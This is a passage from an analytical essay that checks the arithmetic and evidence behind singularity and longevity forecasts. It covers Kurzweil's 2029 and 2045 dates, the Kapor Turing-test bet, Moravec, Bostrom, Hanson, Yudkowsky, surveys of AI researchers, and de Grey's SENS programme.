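Kurzweil's own formula gives a date about four years later than 2045. The appendix uses it to estimate that $1,000 of computing will match all human brains in about 2049, as the 2001 essay had, but the main calculation puts this in the mid-2040s. For 2045, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps for $1,000, so $1 trillion would buy 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, not a billion times. Kurzweil could fairly say that he had held spending at $1 trillion when it would probably keep rising. But if spending grew tenfold every 25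 years, it would reach about $4 trillion by 2045. That would add two doublings of capacity and bring the date forward by less than a year and a half.

A better reply would be that machines as intelligent as people will exist from 2029 and will design better computers faster than people can. In 2004 Kurzweil wrote that acceleration would continue "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". This is Good's argument, and it could justify a sharp change of pace after 2029. But then the twentieth-century chart cannot be the evidence for 2045, since no machine on it designed its successors unaided. The 2045 date would also depend on the 2029 date, because a delay in human-level machines would remove the reason for expecting computers to improve so quickly in the 2030s.

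### Why a billion?

AI Impacts, a research project on artificial intelligence forecasts, asks why the Singularity should happen when a year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human brains. A billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it is less clear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

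Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Kurzweil's real milestone is the year in which $1,000 buys as much computing power as all human brains have, a round number on the chart. World spending of $1 trillion a year is a billion times $1,000, so it buys a billion times as much computing power as all human brains have. If he had measured computing per $1 million, the matching milestone would have been a millionfold excess, and it would have come earlier. The next table uses his formula, with spending fixed at $1 trillion a year, to show how the date depends on this choice.

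| Capacity of a year's new computers, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

Kurzweil could answer that the threshold matters little, since any number between a thousand and a trillion gives a date between 2034 and 2055. He could add that he deliberately chose a high number so that nobody could dispute that human capability had changed. Both replies are reasonable, but they make 2045 the date by which the transformation should be obvious, and it could have begun at any time in the preceding decade or so.

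In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that long-term trends still suggest a date of about 2045. Penguin, his publisher, describes the Singularity of that year as people connecting their brains to artificial intelligence and enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold". This figure doesn't contradict the 2005 one, which measured a year's output of hardware rather than the change in a person's mind. But this different description of the event suggests that Kurzweil is more attached to the date than to any particular threshold.

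AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computers made in one year with all existing brains, when he should count all the computers in use. The error makes little difference to his forecast. If production doubles every year and no computer ever wears out, the total in use is the latest year's output plus half as much from the year before, a quarter as much from the year before that, and so on, which adds up to twice the latest year's output. Correcting the error would make his date at most a year earlier.

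The step from calculations to intelligence is less secure. Kurzweil wrote that the intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but his calculation covers only processing capacity. He argued that machines would use their capacity better than people do because they share knowledge instantly, remember accurately and always run at full power. AI Impacts replies that some advantages over humans do not amount to an overall advantage. Readers could easily confuse processing capacity with intelligence. In an October 2005 review on his website Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker wrote that the new intelligence of 2045 would be a billion times greater than "the entire intellectual heritage of human civilisation", which is a different and much larger claim than one about calculations per second.

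### The argument for 2029

Kurzweil said that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. In 2001 he estimated that a supercomputer would match the capacity of one human brain by 2010 and that a personal computer would do so around 2020, or 2023 according to the formula. He forecast intelligent machines for 2029, well after the first of these dates, because he expected the software to take longer.

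Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods and reproducing them in a computer. He thought the brain was manageable to study because the instructions for building it are short. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, but much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it could be compressed to 30 to 100 million bytes, which he compared with the size of Microsoft Word. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

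This argument limits how complicated the newborn brain's design can be, but a short description may still be hard to understand. The genome acts through the chemistry of a living cell, and nobody can tell from the DNA how a brain region works. Kurzweil also accepted that a brain becomes about a billion times more complex than its genome as it learns, so a machine with the right design would still have to learn.

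Kurzweil relied on Lloyd Watts's computer model of much of the human hearing system as evidence that researchers could turn anatomy into software. The model had five parallel pathways, as the biological system does, and could locate and identify sounds as they arrived. Kurzweil concluded from this and similar projects that models follow soon after the necessary data become available. Since the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, he expected models of every brain region in time for machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

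AI Impacts finds that Kurzweil gives reason to expect the software to come quickly in some sense, but does not measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware progress. He calculated 2045 from a starting value, a growth rate and a target, but for the software he had only a growth rate for the data, with no measure of how much of the brain researchers understood in 2005 or how much they would need to understand.

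Brain scanning is the only part of Kurzweil's argument with enough numbers for a rough check. In 2005 the best widely used non-invasive scanners could distinguish features about a millimetre across. Kurzweil thought that a resolution of 200 nanometres was close to what full reverse-engineering of the brain required. That is 5,000 times finer in each dimension, or about 125 billion times finer by volume. If resolution by volume doubled every year, scanners would reach that level in 37 years, in 2042.

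To meet the 2029 date, researchers would therefore need another way to scan the brain. They could already see enough detail by slicing up a dead brain, but this was much too slow to map all the connections in a human one. Kurzweil thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. In 2001 he expected such robots by around 2030, too late for a machine that had to pass the test in 2029. By 2006 he had moved his forecast for the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to about 2025. This removed the contradiction but left only a few years to scan the brain, understand it and write the software for a human-level machine.

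Kurzweil's best reply to the charge that he had no timetable was the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics said that reading the genome would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. The speed kept increasing, and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The comparison works well for collecting data. But researchers always knew what fraction of the genome they had read because they knew its length, while nobody knew what fraction of the brain's methods remained to be discovered. Without that fraction, a finishing date can't be calculated from a growth rate.

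Kurzweil had a second route to the software. In the 2001 essay he expected programmers to train large neural nets, programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells, to understand written language. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and journals. If this approach worked, a shortage of brain scans alone would not rule out the 2029 forecast, but Kurzweil gave no separate date for when this approach would reach human level.

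Kurzweil may have chosen 2029 partly because his 1999 book has chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The 2019 chapter describes frequent reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions. In the 2029 chapter, machines pass it routinely, and people still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

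In 2002 Kurzweil bet publicly on the 2029 date against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. In *By 2029 no computer*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a site that the Long Now Foundation runs for long-range predictions.

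Turing did not specify how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) supplies rules for both. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third whom the other two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer and are strangers to the judges.

Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories. No human participant may have machine or genetic enhancements beyond what people had in 2001. The computer must then succeed in two ways:

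- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the foils.

The ranking makes the test harder than fooling the judges. A computer could convince all three judges that it was human and still lose because two of the foils seemed more human. Even a perfect imitation could fail by bad luck, since it would have to finish in the top half of the ranking, with ties counting in its favour. Each session includes at least three trials, which should reduce the role of luck, but the rules do not set how many the computer has to win, so the committee would have to decide. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

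Kapor argued that human intelligence grows out of having a body, emotions and a life among other people. He thought people learn mainly from experience and secondarily from books. A judge may ask about anything, including experiences that people rarely put into words, so he expected the judge would eventually identify a machine that had only read about human life. Kurzweil based his case on the growth of computing power and on reverse-engineering the brain, and he expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading.

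In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil examined it, found it lacking and did not claim the money. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine passed properly.

The bet tests Kurzweil's date but not the reasoning behind it. A program trained on text could pass in 2029 even if neuroscientists still did not understand how the brain works, and Kurzweil would win with a machine quite unlike the one he had described. If every machine failed, the result would not show whether the cause was the software, the hardware or the lack of human experience that Kapor had pointed to.

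## Other ways of putting a date on machine intelligence

Others besides Vinge and Kurzweil put dates on machine intelligence. Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated when computers would match the brain, and Hanson worked from the history of economic growth. Yudkowsky objected to extending any trend past the first machine smarter than people. In two surveys, researchers said what they expected.

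### Moravec and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do much the same, so he used them to estimate how many computer instructions would match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

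1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

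This is a hundredth of the figure Kurzweil used in 2005. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that programmers can find equally efficient programs for the rest of the brain, even though they did not know what most of it computes, as they did for the retina.

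Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose machine running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were closely matched. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec thought, Kasparov would have been using 1/300 of it, which is not obviously less plausible.

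Moravec's date also depended on how much he thought the computer should cost. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target of 100 million MIPS, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He instead based his date on when a $1,000 computer would reach the target, which he expected in the 2020s.

He also answered colleagues who pointed out that fifty years of research had barely produced the intelligence of an insect. Between 1960 and 1990, he argued, research budgets shrank about as fast as computers improved, so a typical artificial intelligence program always ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the available power doubled every year, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. This is the best part of his case, because it explains why earlier hopes failed and why later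 ones might not. In a March 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson objected that the argument left unclear whose computer mattered. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

Moravec expected machines to trail people in some abilities even after the hardware was ready. He compared machine progress to water rising over a landscape of human abilities, an image Vinge later borrowed from Hanson. The water had covered arithmetic first and was covering chess in the 1990s. The highest peaks were moving about, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people, which he expected the water to cover within another fifty years, or by about 2048.

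He had been making such estimates since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how they had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Who or what would supply them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort spent on weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
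| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His recollection may be slightly inaccurate, since in 1978 he had still suggested in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". His predicted date moved about 45 years later, largely because he kept lowering his expectations of what anyone would spend. The last two estimates gave nearly the same date, although the later one required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. New data had shown the cost of computing falling faster than before, which offset the higher requirement.

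### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a lower limit. For an upper limit, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together to overcome noise, and a program might replace a whole group with something simpler.

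The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower limit in 2004 and the upper limit in 2015 if speeds doubled every year, or in 2008 and 2024 if they doubled every eighteen months. He added up to ten years for artificial intelligence researchers to get access to such machines.

Bostrom's date of 2004 and Moravec's of the 2020s both come from the figure of 10¹⁴. They differ by twenty years because Bostrom asked when the world's most powerful computer would reach that figure, while Moravec asked when a $1,000 computer would. The next table starts from Moravec's statement that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990 and shows when it would buy computing power equal to a brain's.

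| Operations per second for a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁶ (a hundred times as many) | 2023 | 2040 | 2056 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper limit) | 2027 | 2045 | 2063 |

A hundredfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power equals 6.6 doublings, which shifts the date by seven to thirteen years if each doubling takes one to two years. The growth rate matters more, as it does in Kurzweil's calculation. Someone who accepts Moravec's estimate but expects computing power to double every two years instead of every year would put the date 26 years later.

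Bostrom was more cautious about the growth rate than Moravec or Kurzweil. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, after which forecasters would have to study what was physically possible and accept a wider range of dates. His own date of 2024 for the upper limit is well past the point where he trusted the trend.

Bostrom based his estimate for the software on the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Researchers had rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, and the tissue had learned to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn such different jobs, the brain may depend on a few general learning rules, and researchers may not have to copy thousands of separately designed circuits. Bostrom made "a wild guess"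 that they would know enough by 2012. The experiments are good evidence that the cortex is adaptable, but they do not show how hard its learning rules are to discover. Bostrom acknowledged that some older regions, such as the hippocampus, have no substitute.

He later added four postscripts. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the hardware had passed Moravec's estimate on schedule, but there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. A Swiss project called Blue Brain was planning to simulate a small column of cortex in far more detail than he had assumed. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail would need 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which would move his latest date from 2024 to about 2035.

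In the postscript of March 2008 he corrected a misreading of the abstract, where he had said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman machines would arrive in the first third of the century, by 2033. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent.

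### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised in 2000) uses economic history rather than an estimate of the brain. Hanson tried to describe the output of the human economy over two million years, using 54 data points. Most came from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who had inferred early output from population size. Hanson found that he could fit the data with a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, each much faster than the one before.

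To join two modes he used a formula from economics, in which *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old and new modes:

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch from one mode to the next more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the start of industry, which worked alongside farming.

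He restated the argument for engineers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with rounder numbers.

| Mode | Doubling time in the May 2000 revision | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Speed-up over the previous mode, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | About 60 times |

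The two figures for industry differ because the formula treats the industrial transition as unfinished. The economy was doubling about every fifteen years, but according to this fit, growth was still accelerating toward a doubling time of 6.3 years.

If another transition followed the pattern, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times. Hanson wrote in 2008 that an economy which doubled every fifteen years would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months, so his range fits the 6.3-year figure better.

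To estimate the date, he counted how many times output had doubled in each mode: nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. By that standard, the next transition was already overdue. He also considered the growth of animal brains before humans, which had doubled sixteen times, and got a date of around 2075.

The economic record contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson's method requires successive speed-ups to be independent draws from a single distribution. If they are, each of three draws is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Even if the next transition comes, the odds are two to one that its speed-up will be less than 60-fold or more than 250-fold. Hanson's evidence on brain size adds a third case, but he admitted that the comparison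 becomes more speculative the further back it goes.

The forecast also depends on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. It gave possible doubling times for the next mode from about two and a half weeks to four years, and dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. It did get the new doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

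His wording became more careful too. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In December, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear in that time. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used another model, of investment supply and demand, and gave a much later date for fast growth, in "roughly another century and a half".

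*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, observes that the modern speed-up could come from either a fundamentally new mode or continuous acceleration without separate modes. Hanson had tried a smoothly accelerating curve, but it fitted much worse than separate modes and reached infinity in 2004. He also noted that growth had been fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign that innovation was speeding up. This counts against Kurzweil's view that technology as a whole is accelerating, though both men expected a sharp change this century.

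A growth curve does not show what would cause the next transition. Hanson suggested the cause could be machines that replace human workers, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement to a single industry could have as large an effect. He thought the most promising route was to scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. Factories could make such workers far faster than parents can raise children, their cost would fall with the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more money into improving them. The copies would not have to be smarter than people, so Hanson's singularity, a change in the economy, could happen without the greater-than-human intelligence Vinge was forecasting. Hanson expected good enough scanners and computers in a few decades, but thought accurate models of every type of brain cell might take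 longer.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained that "singularity" had conflicting meanings. He separated three schools of thought and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
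| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, so intelligence rises very rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the three core claims supported one another. Faster progress brings smarter minds sooner, and those minds speed up progress and make the future stranger. But the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law beyond the first superhuman machine to describe the world of 2099 is predicting something that, according to Event Horizon, can't be predicted. They also assume that progress will keep to its old curve after machines that think much faster than people have taken over the research, which contradicts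 the Intelligence Explosion.

Of the three strong claims, only the one about smooth curves produces dates. The other two apply after a smarter mind exists, so they are compatible with predicting when the first such machine will arrive. They conflict much more seriously with Kurzweil's 2045 date than with his 2029 date, because the 2045 date requires the curves to hold for sixteen years after machines match human intelligence.

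Yudkowsky compared his own school's strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the series would die out after about ten. At an average of 1.1, it would keep growing until it met a physical limit. A forecaster trying to date the explosion would need to know when the average would pass one, which a chart of computer prices does not show.

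The strong form of Event Horizon goes too far. Its chess example is that nobody can predict Deep Blue's individual moves without playing as well as Deep Blue. That is true, but a much weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. People might similarly foresee some results of superhuman intelligence even if they couldn't foresee how it would achieve them.

### What researchers expected

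In July 2006, Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference to mark fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field of artificial intelligence. In a poll, participants answered the question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never", so at most 18 per cent expected it by 2056. The median respondent chose "more than 50 years", so the poll gives no median year.

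The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, whose organisers conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). This is a demanding standard, and some respondents may have taken it to include consciousness. Nobody seems to have recorded how many people answered. Muehlhauser thought many were probably students, but *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010) describes them as a "handpicked" group of academic researchers, mostly from other parts of the field.

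In March 2009, Goertzel and his co-authors surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad human-like abilities. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing research on artificial intelligence. The respondents estimated when machines would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about eight), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing humans altogether.

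AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports the median answers for when AI would pass the Turing test: a 10 per cent chance by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The 2040 date comes from a question asking for each person's "best estimate", which at least one participant seems to have understood as something other than a 50 per cent chance. There were only 21 answers, so each median is a single person's answer.

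Respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought a Nobel-level machine might come before one that could pass the Turing test, because passing would require the machine to hide its superiority. Others may have had an easier test in mind. When participants asked what the Turing test meant, the interviewers encouraged them to imagine an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one, which is still much less demanding than the 24 hours of interviews in Kurzweil's bet.

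Participants also said how their dates would change if the field received $100 billion a year, though a typing error meant some read $1 billion. The typical date moved by only a few years. Several participants thought so much money would slow the work by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere because the participants giving them stood to gain from the funding.

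The two conferences attracted different kinds of people. People who think human-level machines are impossible have little reason to attend a conference on building them, so the AGI-09 sample almost certainly leaned towards early dates. The sample's median date for a machine passing the Turing test was still eleven years later than Kurzweil's.

Other surveys of the time have the same weakness. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked online when artificial intelligence would surpass the human level, and most of his 888 respondents expected it within fifty years. AI Impacts notes that the respondents were "friends" of an unspecified kind. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled a small, self-selected group, whose median estimate for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050.

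Goertzel and colleagues concluded that their survey at the AGI-09 conference broadly agreed with Klein's survey and the AI@50 poll, since all three showed that many informed people expected human-level machines around the middle of the century. The AI@50 poll hardly supports this, because 82 per cent of its respondents chose a date after 2056 or no date. The AGI-09 answers are also not independent evidence for the hardware forecasts, since the attendees had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil.

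## When ageing would be brought under control

De Grey expected the first anti-ageing treatments to give middle-aged people about thirty extra years of healthy life, and thought better treatments would arrive before those years ran out. People who benefited from the first treatments might then never die of old age. His forecast therefore combined a date for the first treatments with a claim about how quickly researchers would improve them.

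### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as a person ages. A 50-year-old woman who can expect to live another 30 years will have 29 years left at 51 if medicine makes no progress. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, wrote that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 150 years. At that rate, she will have 29 years and 3 months left at 51. If medicine adds 14 months during the year, she will have 30 years and 2 months left, more than she had at 50.

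| Time medicine adds each year | Years left at 51 | At 60 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 months | 29¼ | 22½ | 7½ |
| 12 months | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 14 months | 30 years 2 months | 31 years 8 months | 35 |

The table subtracts a full year of remaining life expectancy for each year lived. This is slightly too much even without progress, because people who survive a year have outlived some of their contemporaries. The three-month figure overstates the gain for a 50-year-old because it refers to life expectancy at birth, which rises when fewer children die.

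In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) defined the threshold by death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year is about 10 per cent higher for each extra year of age. If medicine cuts the death rate at every age by about 10 per cent a year, a person's risk stops rising. For example, a 60-year-old with a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year would have a 2.6 per cent chance at 70 if death rates at each age stayed the same. The chance at 70 would be 2.1 per cent if those rates fell by 2 per cent a year, and 0.9 per cent, lower than at 60, if they fell by 10 per cent a year.

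De Grey described this rate as "only about 10% per year", but thirty years of it would cut the death rate at each age to about a twenty-fourth of its starting value. The economists whose book he was reviewing had not considered falls of more than 2 per cent a year.

People of nearly the same age would have very different lifespans. People already frail when the first treatments arrived would live perhaps 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while slightly younger people would stay healthy long enough to receive the next treatments. De Grey calculated that if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

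### Staying ahead of untreated damage

The treatments would not have to be perfect. *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007) divided the damage of ageing into easy damage, which the first treatments could remove, and difficult damage, which they could not. If these treatments made 60-year-olds biologically 40, the same people would be biologically 60 again at 80, with 20 years of easy damage and 80 years of difficult damage. Repeating the treatment would then take perhaps ten years off their biological age, and each further repetition would do less.

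Treatments therefore only need to improve faster than untreated damage builds up. De Grey and the programmer Chris Phoenix estimated that researchers would at first have to halve the amount of unrepairable damage every 40 years, and could work more slowly after that. By comparison, Kurzweil's forecast required computers to double in power at least once a year. If de Grey and Phoenix are right, most of the difficulty lies in producing the first treatments.

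Mice do not live long enough to benefit from later improvements in treatment. Making an old mouse young again would give researchers about two years to find a better treatment, while doing the same for a person would give them twenty. Success in mice would show that the repairs work, but not that treatments would keep improving fast enough for people.

De Grey relied on the history of technology to argue that progress would continue after a first breakthrough. People tried for centuries to build a flying machine and failed, but progress was steady after the Wright brothers succeeded. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first jet airliner flew 22 years after that, and Concorde followed after another 20. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003, four years before de Grey's book appeared, and no airline has carried passengers as fast since. De Grey allowed for uneven progress, since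 only the average rate has to stay above the threshold. People with thirty extra years could survive a ten-year stall in research, but not a forty-year one.

### The seven repairs

De Grey called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Negligible senescence means ageing too slow to detect. He and his co-authors set out the reasoning in 2002 in *Time to talk SENS*. They argued that metabolism, the body's normal chemistry, produces damage that eventually causes disease. Preventing the damage would require redesigning metabolism, and treating only the diseases would increasingly fail as damage accumulated. They therefore proposed to remove the damage itself.

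Damage accumulates throughout life, but most people function well until middle age. De Grey concluded that the body tolerates damage below a certain level, so doctors would only have to keep it below that level and would not need to understand all its causes. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006) listed seven kinds of damage and a repair for each.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
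|---|---|
| Cells die or shrink | Replace them with stem cells, or stimulate growth with growth factors and exercise |
| Harmful cells accumulate | Destroy them |
| Changes to genes, or to how cells switch them on and off, cause cancer | Stop all cells from lengthening their telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
| Mutations occur in mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy | Put working copies of 13 genes in the cell nucleus |
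| Waste builds up inside cells | Break it down with enzymes from microbes |
| Waste builds up between cells | Get the immune system to clear it |
| Chemical links stiffen tissue | Break the links with drugs |

Some of these repairs were drastic. The plan to prevent cancer would stop cells from maintaining their telomeres, which tumours must do to keep growing. Healthy stem cells must do this too, so the treatment would eventually stop the body renewing its tissues. De Grey said he had always taken the side effects into account.

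Other gerontologists were mostly looking for drugs that imitate the effects of eating less, which extends life in many laboratory animals. Some expected these drugs to extend human lifespan by 20 to 30 per cent. De Grey expected much less, because he thought food restriction adds roughly six months to a year in every species, which is a large gain only for short-lived animals such as mice.

### De Grey's dates and their conditions

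De Grey's first milestone was what he called robust mouse rejuvenation. Researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. In a strain that normally lives three years, two-year-old mice would live another three years instead of one. The experiment would therefore take about three years, so a result by 2014 would have required working treatments by about 2011.

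In 2004 de Grey thought there was a high probability of reaching this milestone within ten years, given "adequate and focused funding" of perhaps $100 million a year. He thought human treatments were at least 25 years away and could take 100. *From Fantastic Voyage*, an extract from Kurzweil and Grossman's book of the same year, reported a much faster timetable for human treatments and left out the funding condition.

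| Statement | Mice | People | Funding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey, 2004 | Within ten years | At least 25 years, possibly 100 | About $100 million a year for the mouse milestone |
| Kurzweil and Grossman on de Grey's view, 2004 | Within ten years | Five to ten years after mice | None mentioned |
| De Grey, lecture of 2005 | Perhaps a decade | An even chance within about 25 years | Early laboratory work is well funded soon |
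| De Grey, 2007 | A decade or so | Perhaps a decade or two after mice | None attached to the dates |

The 2007 book also uses the years 2016 for mice and 2031 for people in an example of how successive treatments would work. De Grey introduced both dates with the word "suppose", so they are not separate forecasts, though they fit his other estimates.

The even chance by about 2030 is more optimistic than it may look, because all seven repairs have to work. Any one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence would have been enough, but a person with six repairs would still accumulate the seventh kind of damage. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, each needs about a 91 per cent chance of success to give an even chance of all seven. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all seven is only 21 per cent. The repairs are not fully independent, since better gene therapy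 would help with both the mitochondria and the cancer plan. That makes it more likely that they all succeed, but one failure could also delay several repairs.

### Kurzweil's bridges

Kurzweil and Terry Grossman, a physician, described the path to indefinite life as three bridges. On the first, people use existing knowledge of diet, prevention and treatment to stay healthy until biotechnology matures. On the second, biotechnology slows and reverses ageing, which keeps people alive until they reach the third. There, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence allow them to live indefinitely.

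Kurzweil argued for the second bridge by applying the law of accelerating returns to medicine. In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006), he noted that sequencing HIV took 15 years, but sequencing the SARS virus took only 31 days. He believed that biology was becoming an information technology whose power would double every year. In *Reprogramming Biology*, published in Scientific American the same year, he calculated that the technology's capabilities would grow a thousandfold in under ten years and a billionfold in 25.

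| When he said it | What he expected | When it was due |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, with Grossman | More than a year added to life expectancy every year | 2014 |
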